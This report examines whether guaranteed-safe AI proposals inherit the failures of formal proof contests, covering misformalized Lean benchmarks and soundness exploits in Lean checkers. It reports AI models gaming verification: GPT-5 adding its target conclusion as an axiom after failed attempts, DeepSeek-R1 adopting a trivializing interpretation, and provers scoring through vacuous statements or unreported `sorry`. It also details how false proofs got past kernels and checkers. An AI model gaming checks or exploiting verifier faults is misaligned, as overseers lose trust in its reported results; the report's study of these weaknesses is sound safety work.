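# What the gaming of proof contests implies for guaranteed-safe AI proposals

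## What do guaranteed-safe AI proposals promise, and how do they resemble a proof contest?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee using three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* is a formal statement, in terms of the world model, of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, either by a proof or by a sound bound. A sound bound is a limit that the true value provably cannot exceed, such as a maximum probability of failure. The AI system may act only once the verifier has cleared it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and twelve co-authors, sets out the idea in this three-part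 form.

Mathematicians and AI developers already run proof contests, a similar arrangement in which a program decides whether a submitted proof counts. AI systems have sometimes earned credit in these contests for proving misstated theorems or because of faults in the checking software. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes both kinds of failure. Whether guaranteed-safe AI would have the same problems depends on how closely it resembles a proof contest.

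### The promise

The words "relative to the world model" matter because most rules that people care about concern outcomes, such as a rule against a system copying itself to outside computers. Nobody can prove anything about outcomes without a mathematical account of what each output leads to. Some rules need no world model because they concern only the output itself, such as a rule against sending the motor a command above a certain limit.

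Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model of the world that is detailed enough for the specification and setting at hand, rather than a complete one. The model should allow for uncertainty, both about events with known odds and about events whose odds nobody can estimate. It is separate from any world model the AI system may have learned, so the guarantee does not require researchers to be able to interpret the system's internal workings. Proponents expect the guarantee to hold even for a system that behaves well only while people are watching.

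They also argue that something like this is necessary because the main alternatives are inadequate. Developers today mostly test a model, try to provoke it into misbehaving, and release it if the results look acceptable. Such testing cannot by itself give high assurance. It covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, and a deployed system meets others. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. A proof covers every case that the world model allows, including the ones nobody thought of. This is an advantage over testing, but if the world model leaves something out, the proof does not cover every case that can occur.

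*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its priorities, but cautions that the world models this approach requires are still hard to build.

### How a proof assistant reaches a verdict

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and a machine checks them. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) introduces Lean with a theorem about addition, which in full looks like this:

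```
theorem add_comm (n m : Nat) : n + m = m + n := by
  exact Nat.add_comm n m
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that n + m equals m + n for any natural numbers n and m. The part after `by` is the proof, here a one-line command that uses a fact already in Lean's library. Longer proofs use a series of these commands, which Lean users call tactics. Some tactics run elaborate searches, and any of them may contain bugs.

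Those bugs do little harm, because each tactic has to produce a fully explicit piece of proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof against the statement. Lean's developers keep the kernel minimal so that a faulty tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. Rocq has the same design, which computer scientists call the de Bruijn criterion. *What is the kernel?* reproduces Adam Chlipala's formulation, in which a reader who wants to believe a proof can ignore possible bugs in the search for it and rely on the small checker alone. Lean's kernel is small enough that outside programmers can write their own versions and use them to recheck proofs.

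It therefore does not matter whether a proof comes from a professor, a language model or a program trying commands at random. The verdict depends only on the statement, the proof and the kernel.

### What a proof contest adds

This report uses "proof contest" broadly to mean any competition, benchmark or training task in which a program accepts or rejects submitted proofs. The organisers fix a formal statement, and a prover whom nobody has to trust submits a proof of it.

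Lean Eval, a public benchmark from Lean's developers, illustrates this arrangement. The problem-setters write the theorem in a file that solvers must not edit, and solvers write their proofs in separate files. A problem counts as solved if and only if Lean's *Comparator*, a judging program built to support the AIMO competitions (a series of mathematics contests for AI), accepts the result. Comparator checks that the solver has proved the statement the organisers set, that the proof uses no axioms (assumptions accepted without proof) beyond a permitted list, and that Lean's kernel accepts the proof. The organisers say they are not trying to measure whether proofs are readable or reusable.

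AI systems have become very good at this. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes AI agents that proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark for proving programs correct, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar per proof. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI were counting on progress in automated theorem proving to make their guarantees affordable, and that progress has arrived for benchmark problems with ready-made specifications. The paper leaves open how much of the result will carry over to customers' software, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch. Most of the difficulty now lies in deciding what is worth proving, which cheap proofs do not settle.

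### Where the two arrangements match

| Proof contest | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|
| The problem as its author meant it | Safety as people mean it |
| Formal theorem statement | Safety specification |
| Prover | AI system whose outputs come under the check |
| Proof checker (the kernel and the judging program around it) | Verifier |
| Credit on the scoreboard | Permission to act |
| No counterpart | World model |

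The last row is the important exception. The theorem about addition concerns natural numbers, which are fully defined in Lean's library, so no measurement could prove those definitions wrong. A theorem about a robot or a power station concerns equations that somebody chose to represent a physical system, and the system may not follow them.

The table's match between the verifier and a contest's proof kernel is also inexact. A kernel only checks proofs it is given, whereas the verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues propose must produce the guarantee, perhaps with help from a second AI system that writes proofs. If the guarantee is a formal proof, engineers can split the verifier into an untrusted prover and a small checker, which closely resembles a contest. The resemblance is weaker if the guarantee is a bound obtained by another method.

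Otherwise the two have much the same structure. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace a benchmark problem through five steps: an informal problem, its translation into a formal statement, the prover's attempt, the kernel's check and the reported score. Only the kernel's check gives mathematical certainty, so the steps before and after it need some other kind of assurance. The same is true of a safety guarantee, because people must turn what they want into a specification before the check, and install and run whatever passed afterwards.

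In their manual, Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. They reserve their strictest checking procedure for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces, high-reward proof competitions and unaligned AI.

### From "verified" to "safe"

The documentation for Lean's judging program puts its guarantee in conditional form. It lists six assumptions, among them that the organisers control the statement file, that the sandbox around the submitted code holds, and that the kernel is correct. Only then does it list what an accepted proof guarantees. The step from "verified" to "safe" deserves the same treatment, and it needs four premises:

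1. The specification captures what people want.
2. The world model covers everything that matters to the specification.
3. The checker is sound, so that it accepts no proof of a false statement.
4. The system that runs is the system that the checker examined.

If all four premises hold, the system is safe in the sense people intended. If any fails, the system may still behave well, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it. A proof contest needs its own versions of the premises about the specification, the checker and the thing examined, but not the one about the world model.

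A standard textbook problem shows how the premises work. Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014), in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, describe a water tank whose level x must never exceed a maximum M. A controller sets the net flow f into the tank, and may change it only once in every interval of length ε. Its rule is to choose a flow no greater than the remaining room divided by the length of the interval:

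f ≤ (M − x) / ε

The proof is short. In the model, the level changes at the rate f between decisions, so after a time t it is x + f·t. If f is positive, the level is highest at the end of the interval, when it is at most x + ((M − x)/ε)·ε = M. If f is zero or negative, the level does not rise. Either way, the next interval begins with the water at or below M, so the same argument applies to it and to every interval after it.

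In the notation of Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the theorem has the form P → [α]Q, which means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every run of α. P is the assumption that the tank starts within its limits, and Q is the specification, x ≤ M. The symbol α stands for the controller and the water together, including the equation for how the level changes. The world model is therefore part of the theorem, and a checker takes it as given.

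For example, suppose the maximum is 200 centimetres, the interval is 10 seconds and the present level is 180 centimetres. The rule then permits a rise of at most 2 centimetres per second. At that rate, the water reaches the limit exactly when the interval ends.

Suppose now that the tank supplies a cooling system and must never run dry. The specification sets an upper limit but no lower one, so a controller that drains the tank and leaves it empty satisfies x ≤ M, and its proof is, if anything, easier. The starting assumption can also be wrong. Platzer notes that a similar formula, about a bouncing ball, is automatically true whenever its starting assumption is false. If an engineer entered the level in centimetres and the limit in metres, the theorem would still be true of a tank that starts below its limit, but it would not apply to the real tank, whose level would be entered as 180 and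 its limit as 2.

Even if the specification is right, the model of the physics may be wrong. If rain through an open hatch adds half a centimetre per second, the level reaches 205 centimetres. If the gauge reads 5 centimetres low, the controller receives a reading of 175 and permits 2.5 centimetres per second, and the level also reaches 205. Neither failure reveals an error in the proof, because the model includes neither an open hatch nor a faulty gauge.

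Leaving out the physics does not solve the problem. *HyPLC* (2019) combined the controller code of a two-tank water-treatment testbed with equations for the flow of water. It found conditions under which a tank could overflow, and others in which the pump could drain the first tank while keeping the second from running low. Whether either happens depends on flow rates and timing, which the code alone does not determine. The paper also compared its model with recorded data from the real system. The premise about the world model needs this kind of evidence, which no proof can supply.

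A fault in the checker is different because the theorem itself is false. For example, a controller that permits twice the proper flow could raise the water from 180 centimetres to 220, so no valid proof of its safety exists. A checker with a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept proofs of false statements, might still accept an invalid proof, and proof assistants have had such bugs. An engineer working in good faith would be unlikely to find such a proof by accident, but a program that searches huge numbers of candidates for anything the checker will accept is more likely to.

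Finally, even if everything is correct on paper, the valve may run code that differs from what was proved safe. Say the installed code rounds the permitted flow to a whole number because the valve accepts nothing finer. At a level of 185, the rule permits 1.5 centimetres per second, but the code sends 2, and the water reaches 205. *HyPLC* narrows this gap by translating its corrected model back into controller code, using a compiler that it shows preserves the safety proof. Some gap remains because the code still has to run on a physical machine. The operating-system kernel seL4 (an unrelated use of the word "kernel") has a celebrated machine-checked proof of correctness. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, that proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code in one version are correct, that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and that the hardware behaves as the formal model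 predicts.

seL4's developers do not regard such assumptions as defects. Their argument is that an exhaustive list of them cuts the work of trusting a system from many thousands of lines of code to a few small, specific pieces that people can understand. This is the best case for a conditional guarantee, and it depends on the pieces being small. For the tank they are: one inequality, one equation and a few lines of control code. An AI system that acts among people would need a far larger specification and world model, and someone would have to judge whether each was right.

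## How can a correct proof earn credit for the wrong theorem?

Judging whether a formal statement is right is hard even in pure mathematics, where statements do not have to describe the physical world. A formal statement that differs in meaning from its informal original is a *misformalization*, and a prover can earn full credit for proving it even though nobody asked for that theorem. Rechecking the proof will not reveal the error, because the proof is correct.

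### Impossible assumptions and missing negative numbers

One kind of misformalization has assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Take the claim that every real number x with x² = −1 equals 7:

```
theorem seven (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = -1) : x = 7 := by
  exfalso
  linarith [sq_nonneg x]
```

No real number has a square of −1, so the claim has no counterexample, and Lean accepts it. The first line of the proof, `exfalso`, changes the goal to deriving a contradiction from the assumptions, because anything follows from a contradiction. The second line derives one from the fact that squares are never negative. Neither line uses the number 7, so the same proof would show that x equals 8. This is a *vacuous theorem*, a statement that is true only because its assumptions can never all hold.

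Arithmetic causes another kind of trouble. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, and the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negatives, so subtraction on them stops at zero, and 2 − 3 = 0 is a theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks on which day t, from 1 to 6, the quantity P = t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But the formal version makes t a natural number, so 4 − 24 becomes 0 and P comes out as 180, which makes the correct answer unprovable.

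The same rule can make a statement too easy to prove. Suppose the engineer of the water tank wrote the specification as "the remaining room, M − x, is never below zero" and measured both M and x in whole centimetres as natural numbers. At a level of 205 and a limit of 200, the remaining room is 200 − 205 = 0, so the overflowing tank satisfies the specification, as does every other tank.

### A vacuous problem in miniF2F, and the ProverBench release

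Both effects occurred in mathd_algebra_275, a problem in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of competition problems. In the original, the fourth root of 11 raised to the power 3x − 3 equals 1/5, and the task is to find the same root raised to the power 6x + 2. The answer is 121/25. The Lean version used 11 to the power 1/4 for the fourth root, but with 1 and 4 as natural numbers. Division on natural numbers rounds down, so 1/4 is 0. Since 11⁰ = 1, and 1 to any power is 1, the assumption reduces to 1 = 1/5, which is false for every x, so the theorem is vacuous.

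DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "solved" this problem by `exfalso`, while a rival model, Kimina-Prover, did not solve it. Thomas Zhu reported the case on the Lean community's forum in May 2025 and noted that both models' teams had missed the error. The startup Harmonic had already corrected the error in its own copy of miniF2F, but other groups went on using uncorrected copies.

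The discussion had begun with a different benchmark, ProverBench, a set of 325 formal problems that DeepSeek had just released. In *ProverBench*, Rute (2025) feared that many of them would turn out to be impossible or trivially true. Other forum members found examples within hours. Niels Voss looked at three number-theory problems and found mistakes in all of them. Another problem was to find the derivative of eˣ at the point e, but its file never defined e, so Lean treated it as an arbitrary real number, though the theorem happened to be true anyway.

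Alex Meiburg noticed a worse flaw, which he estimated to affect about a third of the dataset. The problem files declared axioms where they should have stated assumptions. One problem concerned a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3. The file asserted this as an axiom, but the way it introduced T made the axiom apply to every linear function of the same type. That includes the zero function, so the axiom implies that 0 = 3, from which a prover can prove anything. Rute pointed out that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" some of these problems that way and raised its score, though nobody in the discussion showed that it had.

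### How common the errors are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors systematically in an audit published in June 2026. It covers five Lean benchmarks: miniF2F (488 problems), ProofNet (371 undergraduate problems), FormalMath (5,560 problems of mixed difficulty), CombiBench (100 combinatorics problems) and ProverBench. Several of these have competing versions. The audit includes 13 versions in all, seven of them of miniF2F, with a total of 10,318 statements, many of them duplicates.

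The main tool was a set of checking programs written in Lean. Some look for risky arithmetic. Wherever a statement subtracts b from a on natural numbers, one program tries to prove from the problem's assumptions that b is no greater than a, and reports a finding only if it can't. Similar programs check division, square roots and logarithms, since Lean also assigns values to 1/0 and √−1 (both are 0). Other programs look for outright failures. One tries small values to find a counterexample, one tries to derive a contradiction from the assumptions, and one flags any axiom that a problem file adds.

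The programs produced 4,833 findings, of which the audit counts 398 as mechanically certified, meaning that a machine can confirm the fault. The total counts warnings, not all of which are errors. When the researchers labelled 55 arithmetic warnings from ProverBench by hand, they judged 42 to be real problems. The certified findings are more reliable, but more than half of them (208) come from ProverBench, where 199 findings are added axioms. No benchmark should allow added axioms, but the program flags them without first deriving a contradiction, so these findings do not necessarily represent 199 false or vacuous theorems.

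The certified count also omits some faults, because a program that checks only the formal statement cannot detect that part of the original is missing. The researchers therefore tested language models as reviewers on 92 problems whose faults were already known. The two featured models caught about 90% of the faults, but at least 70% of their alarms were false.

Human review finds far more than the checking programs, which certified only five findings in the original ProofNet. *Ground False*, a 2026 study that combined Lean checks, a language-model judge and human reviewers, examined 367 ProofNet statements and found 104 of them false. Another 100 were not false but did not match their originals, so 56% were unfaithful in total. The same procedure gave rates from 4.8% to 60% in six other benchmarks, and the study attributes the differences mainly to how carefully people had curated each one.

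Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort faults into three families according to the repair they need. *Fidelity issues* arise when someone translates a problem into Lean, and call for better review. *Evaluation loopholes* arise when the judging program accepts something it should not, such as an added axiom, and call for stricter judging. *Maintenance issues* include errors in the original problem and changes of meaning as Lean's library evolves, and call for upkeep. These are some of their examples:

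| Problem | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 1983, problem 6 (miniF2F) | The original asks for an inequality and for the cases of equality; some versions keep only the inequality | Easier than intended |
| Olympiad shortlist 2011, C6 (early CombiBench) | To make N the smallest period of a repeating word, the statement says that no smaller number is a period, but 0 always counts as one in Lean | Vacuous |
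| Asian Pacific Olympiad 1991, problem 2 (early CombiBench) | The statement does not say that the 997 points are distinct | False |
| Number theory, problem 2 (ProverBench) | The original swaps two variables in its formula | False |

A model exploited the CombiBench shortlist problem. It derived the contradiction about the period 0 and finished the proof with `exfalso`, without proving anything about repeating words.

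### What the errors do to scores

Two of the statements in the table help a prover and two make success impossible, so errors can raise or lower a score. To measure the lowering effect, Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 unprovable statements with certified faults. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller version of DeepSeek's model, solved none of the originals and 3 of the corrected versions, and Kimina-Prover-8B went from none to 2. They also compared ProofNet with ProofNet#, a corrected edition that repairs statements weaker than their originals, and found that the corrections lowered the pass rates of the provers they tested. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

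A specification can be wrong because it is impossible to meet or because it is too weak. Both errors are a nuisance in a contest, but for guaranteed-safe AI the second is much more serious. An impossible specification keeps a safe system switched off, which loses the system's benefits but is noticeable. A specification that is too weak lets an unsafe system act, and the verifier's output doesn't show the mistake.

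Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, another 2026 audit, examined the proofs as well as the statements. They applied four checks:

- which axioms each proof relies on;
- whether it uses any tactic from a forbidden list;
- whether a search for counterexamples shows the statement to be false;
- how closely the formal statement matches the informal one, according to an automatic score.

The results on the proofs themselves favour the provers. The audit covered 635 published miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof, and all of them passed the kernel-level audit when the rules allowed trust in Lean's compiler. Under stricter rules that trust only the kernel, all the DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the Kimina proofs passed. The other 11 used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code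 and so relies on the compiler being correct. (DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did earn some credit elsewhere through a fault in the checking software, which is a separate matter from misstated theorems.)

The formal statements did less well. The matching score rated 15.2% of the DeepSeek items from miniF2F's test set as misaligned with their informal originals. This is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate human experts found in an earlier project, ReForm. The agreement is reassuring about the overall rate, but the score may not have flagged the same problems as the experts. We also can't tell from a mismatch whether the formal version is easier or harder.

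Yang and colleagues could not audit a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, because the files released as its miniF2F proofs contained only the benchmark's statements, with `sorry` where the proofs should be. Outsiders cannot confirm the system's results from those files, though the missing proofs are not evidence against the results.

### Open problems with easier versions

Errors in a formal statement are harder to catch for an open problem than for a textbook exercise, because a reviewer has no known proof to compare the statement with. An error can go unnoticed until a person or program solves the problem suspiciously easily.

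*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open research problems. Its maintainers and contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations so far. They distinguish three kinds of error: the formalizer mistranslated a clear informal problem, the informal problem left something unstated, or the informal problem was itself wrong. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the whole collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs by hand, they mostly find misstated problems.

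The best-known case is Erdős Problem 124, a question left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved the formal version in Lean without human help. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked the Lean forum whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, from two 1997 problem collections, and its solution did not appear to apply to the harder one, from the original 1996 paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as noting that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, without which the problem follows from a known result.

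This may not count as a misformalization, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it one. Bloom considered the Lean statement a correct version of something Erdős did ask, and speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the question in 1997. The formal statement did contain one unintended extra assumption, according to *Formal Conjectures*, but Aristotle's proof did not need it. The error was therefore probably in Erdős's wording, and even a perfect translation into Lean would have produced the same easy theorem. People who ask for a safety guarantee can likewise write a specification that differs from what they mean.

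Erdős Problem 728 turned out better. The website's wording was vague, and an AI proof first settled one reading, though no one was sure it was the right one. Forum participants then worked out which version Erdős had probably intended. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that a user named Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026 whether its argument could extend to that version, and that the community came to regard the problem as fully solved. The formal proof was sound at every stage, but it took a public discussion to decide what it proved.

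The largest set of examples comes from AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine accepted proofs or disproofs solved only four or five problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the nine statements belong to seven problems, four of which are unambiguously solved. A fifth, Problem 741, now counts as solved, although it remains open under one meaning of "density". The system settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138, so both problems remain open.

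Resolving a weaker statement can achieve more than the original question required. For Problem 26, one of the four clear successes, the system *disproved* a weaker variant of the conjecture, which means the original conjecture is also false.

Other evidence shows that provers do not depend on bad statements. Adamczewski and Bloom built their own benchmark from 68 conjectures that Bloom picked for interest and difficulty. Where no formal statement existed, software wrote one and Bloom checked it against the original. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 within the standard budget of $300 per conjecture, and three more in extra attempts with larger budgets or different settings. One of those three, Problem 1, dates from 1931. Four other models resolved none. Bloom wrote up GPT-6 Astra's five solutions informally and treats them as settling the original conjectures.

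Most errors in a well-kept collection do not make a statement easier to prove. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, none of them listed as open problems, found 14 that did not match their originals. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard to prove, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended.

### Did the provers look for bad statements?

A prover can earn credit from a faulty theorem statement without looking for faults, if the methods it applies to every problem happen to succeed on that one. Training may instead have taught it to look for faults, since rewarding accepted proofs also rewards proofs of vacuous theorems. Zhu suggested that this might have happened to DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

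The miniF2F case cannot show whether the prover learned to exploit faulty statements. Zhu observed that one routine command, which simplifies the assumption, is enough to prove mathd_algebra_275. A prover that had not learned to exploit faulty statements would also try that command early and find the contradiction. Evidence of a learned habit would have to come from many problems, for instance if a model tried to derive contradictions from sound assumptions far more often after training than before. None of the audits above measured this.

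*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested a similar case. The researchers gave the general-purpose models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English and had them write both the formal statements and the proofs, so the models could have written statements that were easier to prove. In some runs the researchers specified which answer to prove, even when it was wrong, and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof, and the study found no systematic gaming.

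The behaviour changed when the researchers split the task in two and told the models to keep their first formal statement fixed while proving it. GPT-5 added axioms 107 times in 909 runs, and in more than half of the cases the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. This tended to happen after earlier attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 rarely altered a statement, but it sometimes mistranslated the problem at the start. In one case it wrote in its reasoning that a certain interpretation would make the theorem trivial, and then adopted that interpretation.

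So the evidence favours the innocent explanation for most of the benchmark cases, with signs that a model may take a shortcut when honest attempts fail. In a contest, Lean's Comparator would reject GPT-5's shortcut, which was to add axioms, but it would not detect DeepSeek-R1's, a mistranslation, if the organisers had used that model to write the official statement.

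## How have false proofs passed the checker?

Accepting a valid proof of a misstated theorem is not an error in the checking software, but Lean's checks have also accepted invalid proofs. Between April 2025 and September 2026, people and AI systems found about a dozen ways to get invalid proofs accepted. The faults were at very different points between the text of a proof and the final verdict.

The usual way to demonstrate such a fault is to prove `False`, Lean's name for a statement that has no valid proof. Any statement follows from `False`, and several people have used it to "prove" famous results. These "proofs" contain no ideas about the problems themselves, so a refutation of the Collatz conjecture obtained this way reveals a fault just as serious as a proof that 0 = 1 would.

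### From source text to verdict

Lean's front end first turns a proof's source text into fully explicit expressions, running the tactics in the process. This step is called *elaboration*. Every expression in Lean has a type. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type, so checking a proof means checking its type. The kernel type-checks each finished definition or theorem, and Lean then adds the ones that pass to the *environment*, the record of everything accepted so far.

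Most users stop after Lean's first check. Someone who distrusts the author can save the environment to a file and have a separate program check it again. The file can be an `.olean` file, which is close to a copy of Lean's memory, or a plain-text export that lists each declaration. A tool called lean4checker rechecks `.olean` files with Lean's own kernel. Nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, reads the plain-text export and shares no code with the official kernel.

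Source files can also contain *metaprograms*, which Lean runs during elaboration. Mathematicians use them to add notation and tactics, but a hostile author can use them to change what the word `theorem` does, or to send a declaration directly to the kernel, skipping the front end's usual checks. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* (2026), a wager between two formal-methods specialists who sign as Max and Thomas, describes both tricks. Most of the exploits below rely on the second.

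| Stage | What should happen | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | The front end builds explicit expressions and reports any gaps | DeepSeek-Prover-V2's unfinished proofs, spring 2025 |
| Kernel, with untrusted code running beside it | The kernel receives well-formed expressions and checks them | Malformed number, January 2026; bug #14484, July 2026 |
| Kernel, even on a clean export | The kernel rejects every invalid proof | Collatz "disproof", July 2026; further bugs in August |
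| Independent checker | A second program catches what the kernel missed | Older nanoda on the Collatz "disproof"; nanoda again in August |
| Compiled code, if the proof uses it | The compiled program computes what its logical definition prescribes | Short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 |

### Unfinished proofs that the kernel never saw

On 30 April 2025 Jiang (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, told the Lean forum that DeepSeek's new model had set a record on PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from the undergraduate Putnam competition. DeepSeek had reported 49 solved problems. The next day another member, Wang Jingting, pointed out that both proofs in an appendix to DeepSeek's paper used a command called `apply?` and did not seem to prove anything difficult.

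The `apply?` command helps people who are stuck by searching Lean's library for a theorem that might finish the current step. If no suggestion finishes it, the command fills the gap with the placeholder `sorry`, so the user does not get an error about a step they are still working on. Lean should then warn that the theorem uses `sorry`.

In Lean 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, the warning could disappear. According to *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), when a proof combined `apply?` with a certain jump between type levels, Lean did not report the `sorry`, add the theorem to the environment or send the proof to the kernel. DeepSeek had apparently relied on a program that passes code to Lean and reads back the messages, so the proof counted as a success because no warning or error came back.

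The missing warning also misled Auguste Poiroux, one of the people investigating. He rechecked all the published miniF2F proofs in version 4.9.0 and at first found nothing wrong. Pietro Monticone then pointed to an incomplete proof in the set, and Poiroux realised within minutes that his check had depended on that warning. Numina's Kimina Lean Server, a checking service from another group, did flag one of the appendix proofs as incomplete.

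The affected proofs had at most a small effect on the scores. Rute counted at least three, one in miniF2F and two among the smaller 7B model's PutnamBench solutions. He expected the miniF2F score to fall by one problem, less than a percentage point. The Goedel-Prover-V2 paper later credited DeepSeek's large model with 47 PutnamBench problems instead of 49, but the two known bad proofs came from the small model, so they do not obviously explain the difference.

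Rute noted that lean4checker, which he otherwise called the gold standard, would have missed the fault on its own. That tool rechecks every theorem in the environment, and this theorem was not there. The command `#print axioms`, which lists the assumptions behind a theorem, would have caught the fault, but only by accident, by reporting that no such theorem existed. A judge needs to check both that every recorded theorem is valid and that the required theorem is on record.

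Rute first called this a soundness bug but withdrew the term when the mathematician Patrick Massot objected that the term refers to the kernel. The kernel never accepted a false proof, and it would have rejected these if Lean had passed them on. DeepSeek was exposed partly because it used an old version of Lean, and the developers had already fixed the front end in later versions. This doesn't settle whether training had taught the model to use the fault.

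### A malformed number

In January 2026, Hanson posted a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that reached the kernel (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*). The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The "proof" was a few lines long and passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify, which compares a submitted proof with the original statement and runs it through the kernel again.

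The exploit used a metaprogram to place a malformed object in memory, a negative number labelled as a natural number, and pass it to Lean's kernel inside an otherwise ordinary definition. The kernel's fast built-in arithmetic for natural numbers does not check that its inputs are well formed, and with this number it returned true for two comparisons that contradict each other.

SafeVerify did not detect the malformed object because it read an `.olean` file, which preserved the object intact. Lean's judging program, Comparator, did not accept the false proof because it first has the submission written out as text. This turned the object into an ordinary positive number, so the contradiction disappeared.

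Henrik Böving, Comparator's developer, thought the main problem was how `.olean` files are loaded, and that the natural numbers were secondary. The checker copies an author's data straight into its memory and follows whatever pointers the data contains, and no kernel can guard against everything a hostile author might put there. He described everyday Lean as a fast option for well-meaning users, and suspected that a patient attacker could exploit Rocq's kernel in the same way, since it also assumes its data isn't malicious.

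The maintainer of SafeVerify released a fix five and a half hours after Hanson's post. SafeVerify was always meant to ban the unsafe definitions that the exploit needed, but it checked for them only after a step that discarded them. Hanson noted that someone could in principle have used the exploit to claim bounties on Theorem Marketplace, a website that pays for proofs automatically. The site was using play money at the time because its developer was not confident that the checking was robust.

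### The Collatz "disproof"

None of this showed an error in the kernel's own rules. In March 2026 Tristan Stérin searched for such errors with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic. The search produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, a version of Lean's kernel written in Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin cautioned against ranking the systems by these results, because experts had given the search better tips about some systems than others.

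Lean's record was clean until July. Patrick Hulin found the first bug, #14484, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel already rejected definitions and theorems containing dangling variables, which nothing in the expression introduces, but it did not check for them in *opaque* definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. A metaprogram could use this gap to prove anything. Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July and played down the danger in *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, in the Lean Language Reference, saying that the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat more directly, and that Comparator was not affected.

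A more serious case came three days later, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it.

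Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, traced the cause in a postmortem excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug concerned *inductive types*, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is nested when its members contain another structure filled with members of the same type. For instance, each branch of a tree might hold a list of smaller trees.

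The kernel handles nesting by building an auxiliary type that stands for the list inside the tree. Suppose the list's type also includes a *phantom parameter*, a label that nothing in the list's contents refers to. The kernel left this label out of the auxiliary type, then checked that type without checking the expression written as the label. An author could therefore write a label that broke the typing rules and derive `False` from it.

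Lean's front end does check the label, so Kumar's file had to send its declaration directly to the kernel to trigger the bug. Thomas, one of the two bettors, observes that if the same declaration is written as normal Lean source, the front end rejects it before it reaches the kernel. The DeepSeek case was the reverse, since the front end failed there and the kernel would have caught the error.

Nanoda should have caught the problem, because it did check the phantom parameter. But the older copy did not verify that *projections*, which are expressions that extract one field from a structure, named the right type. Kumar's proof put a faulty projection of this kind in the phantom parameter. The official kernel accepted it without checking it, and nanoda's check failed to detect the fault.

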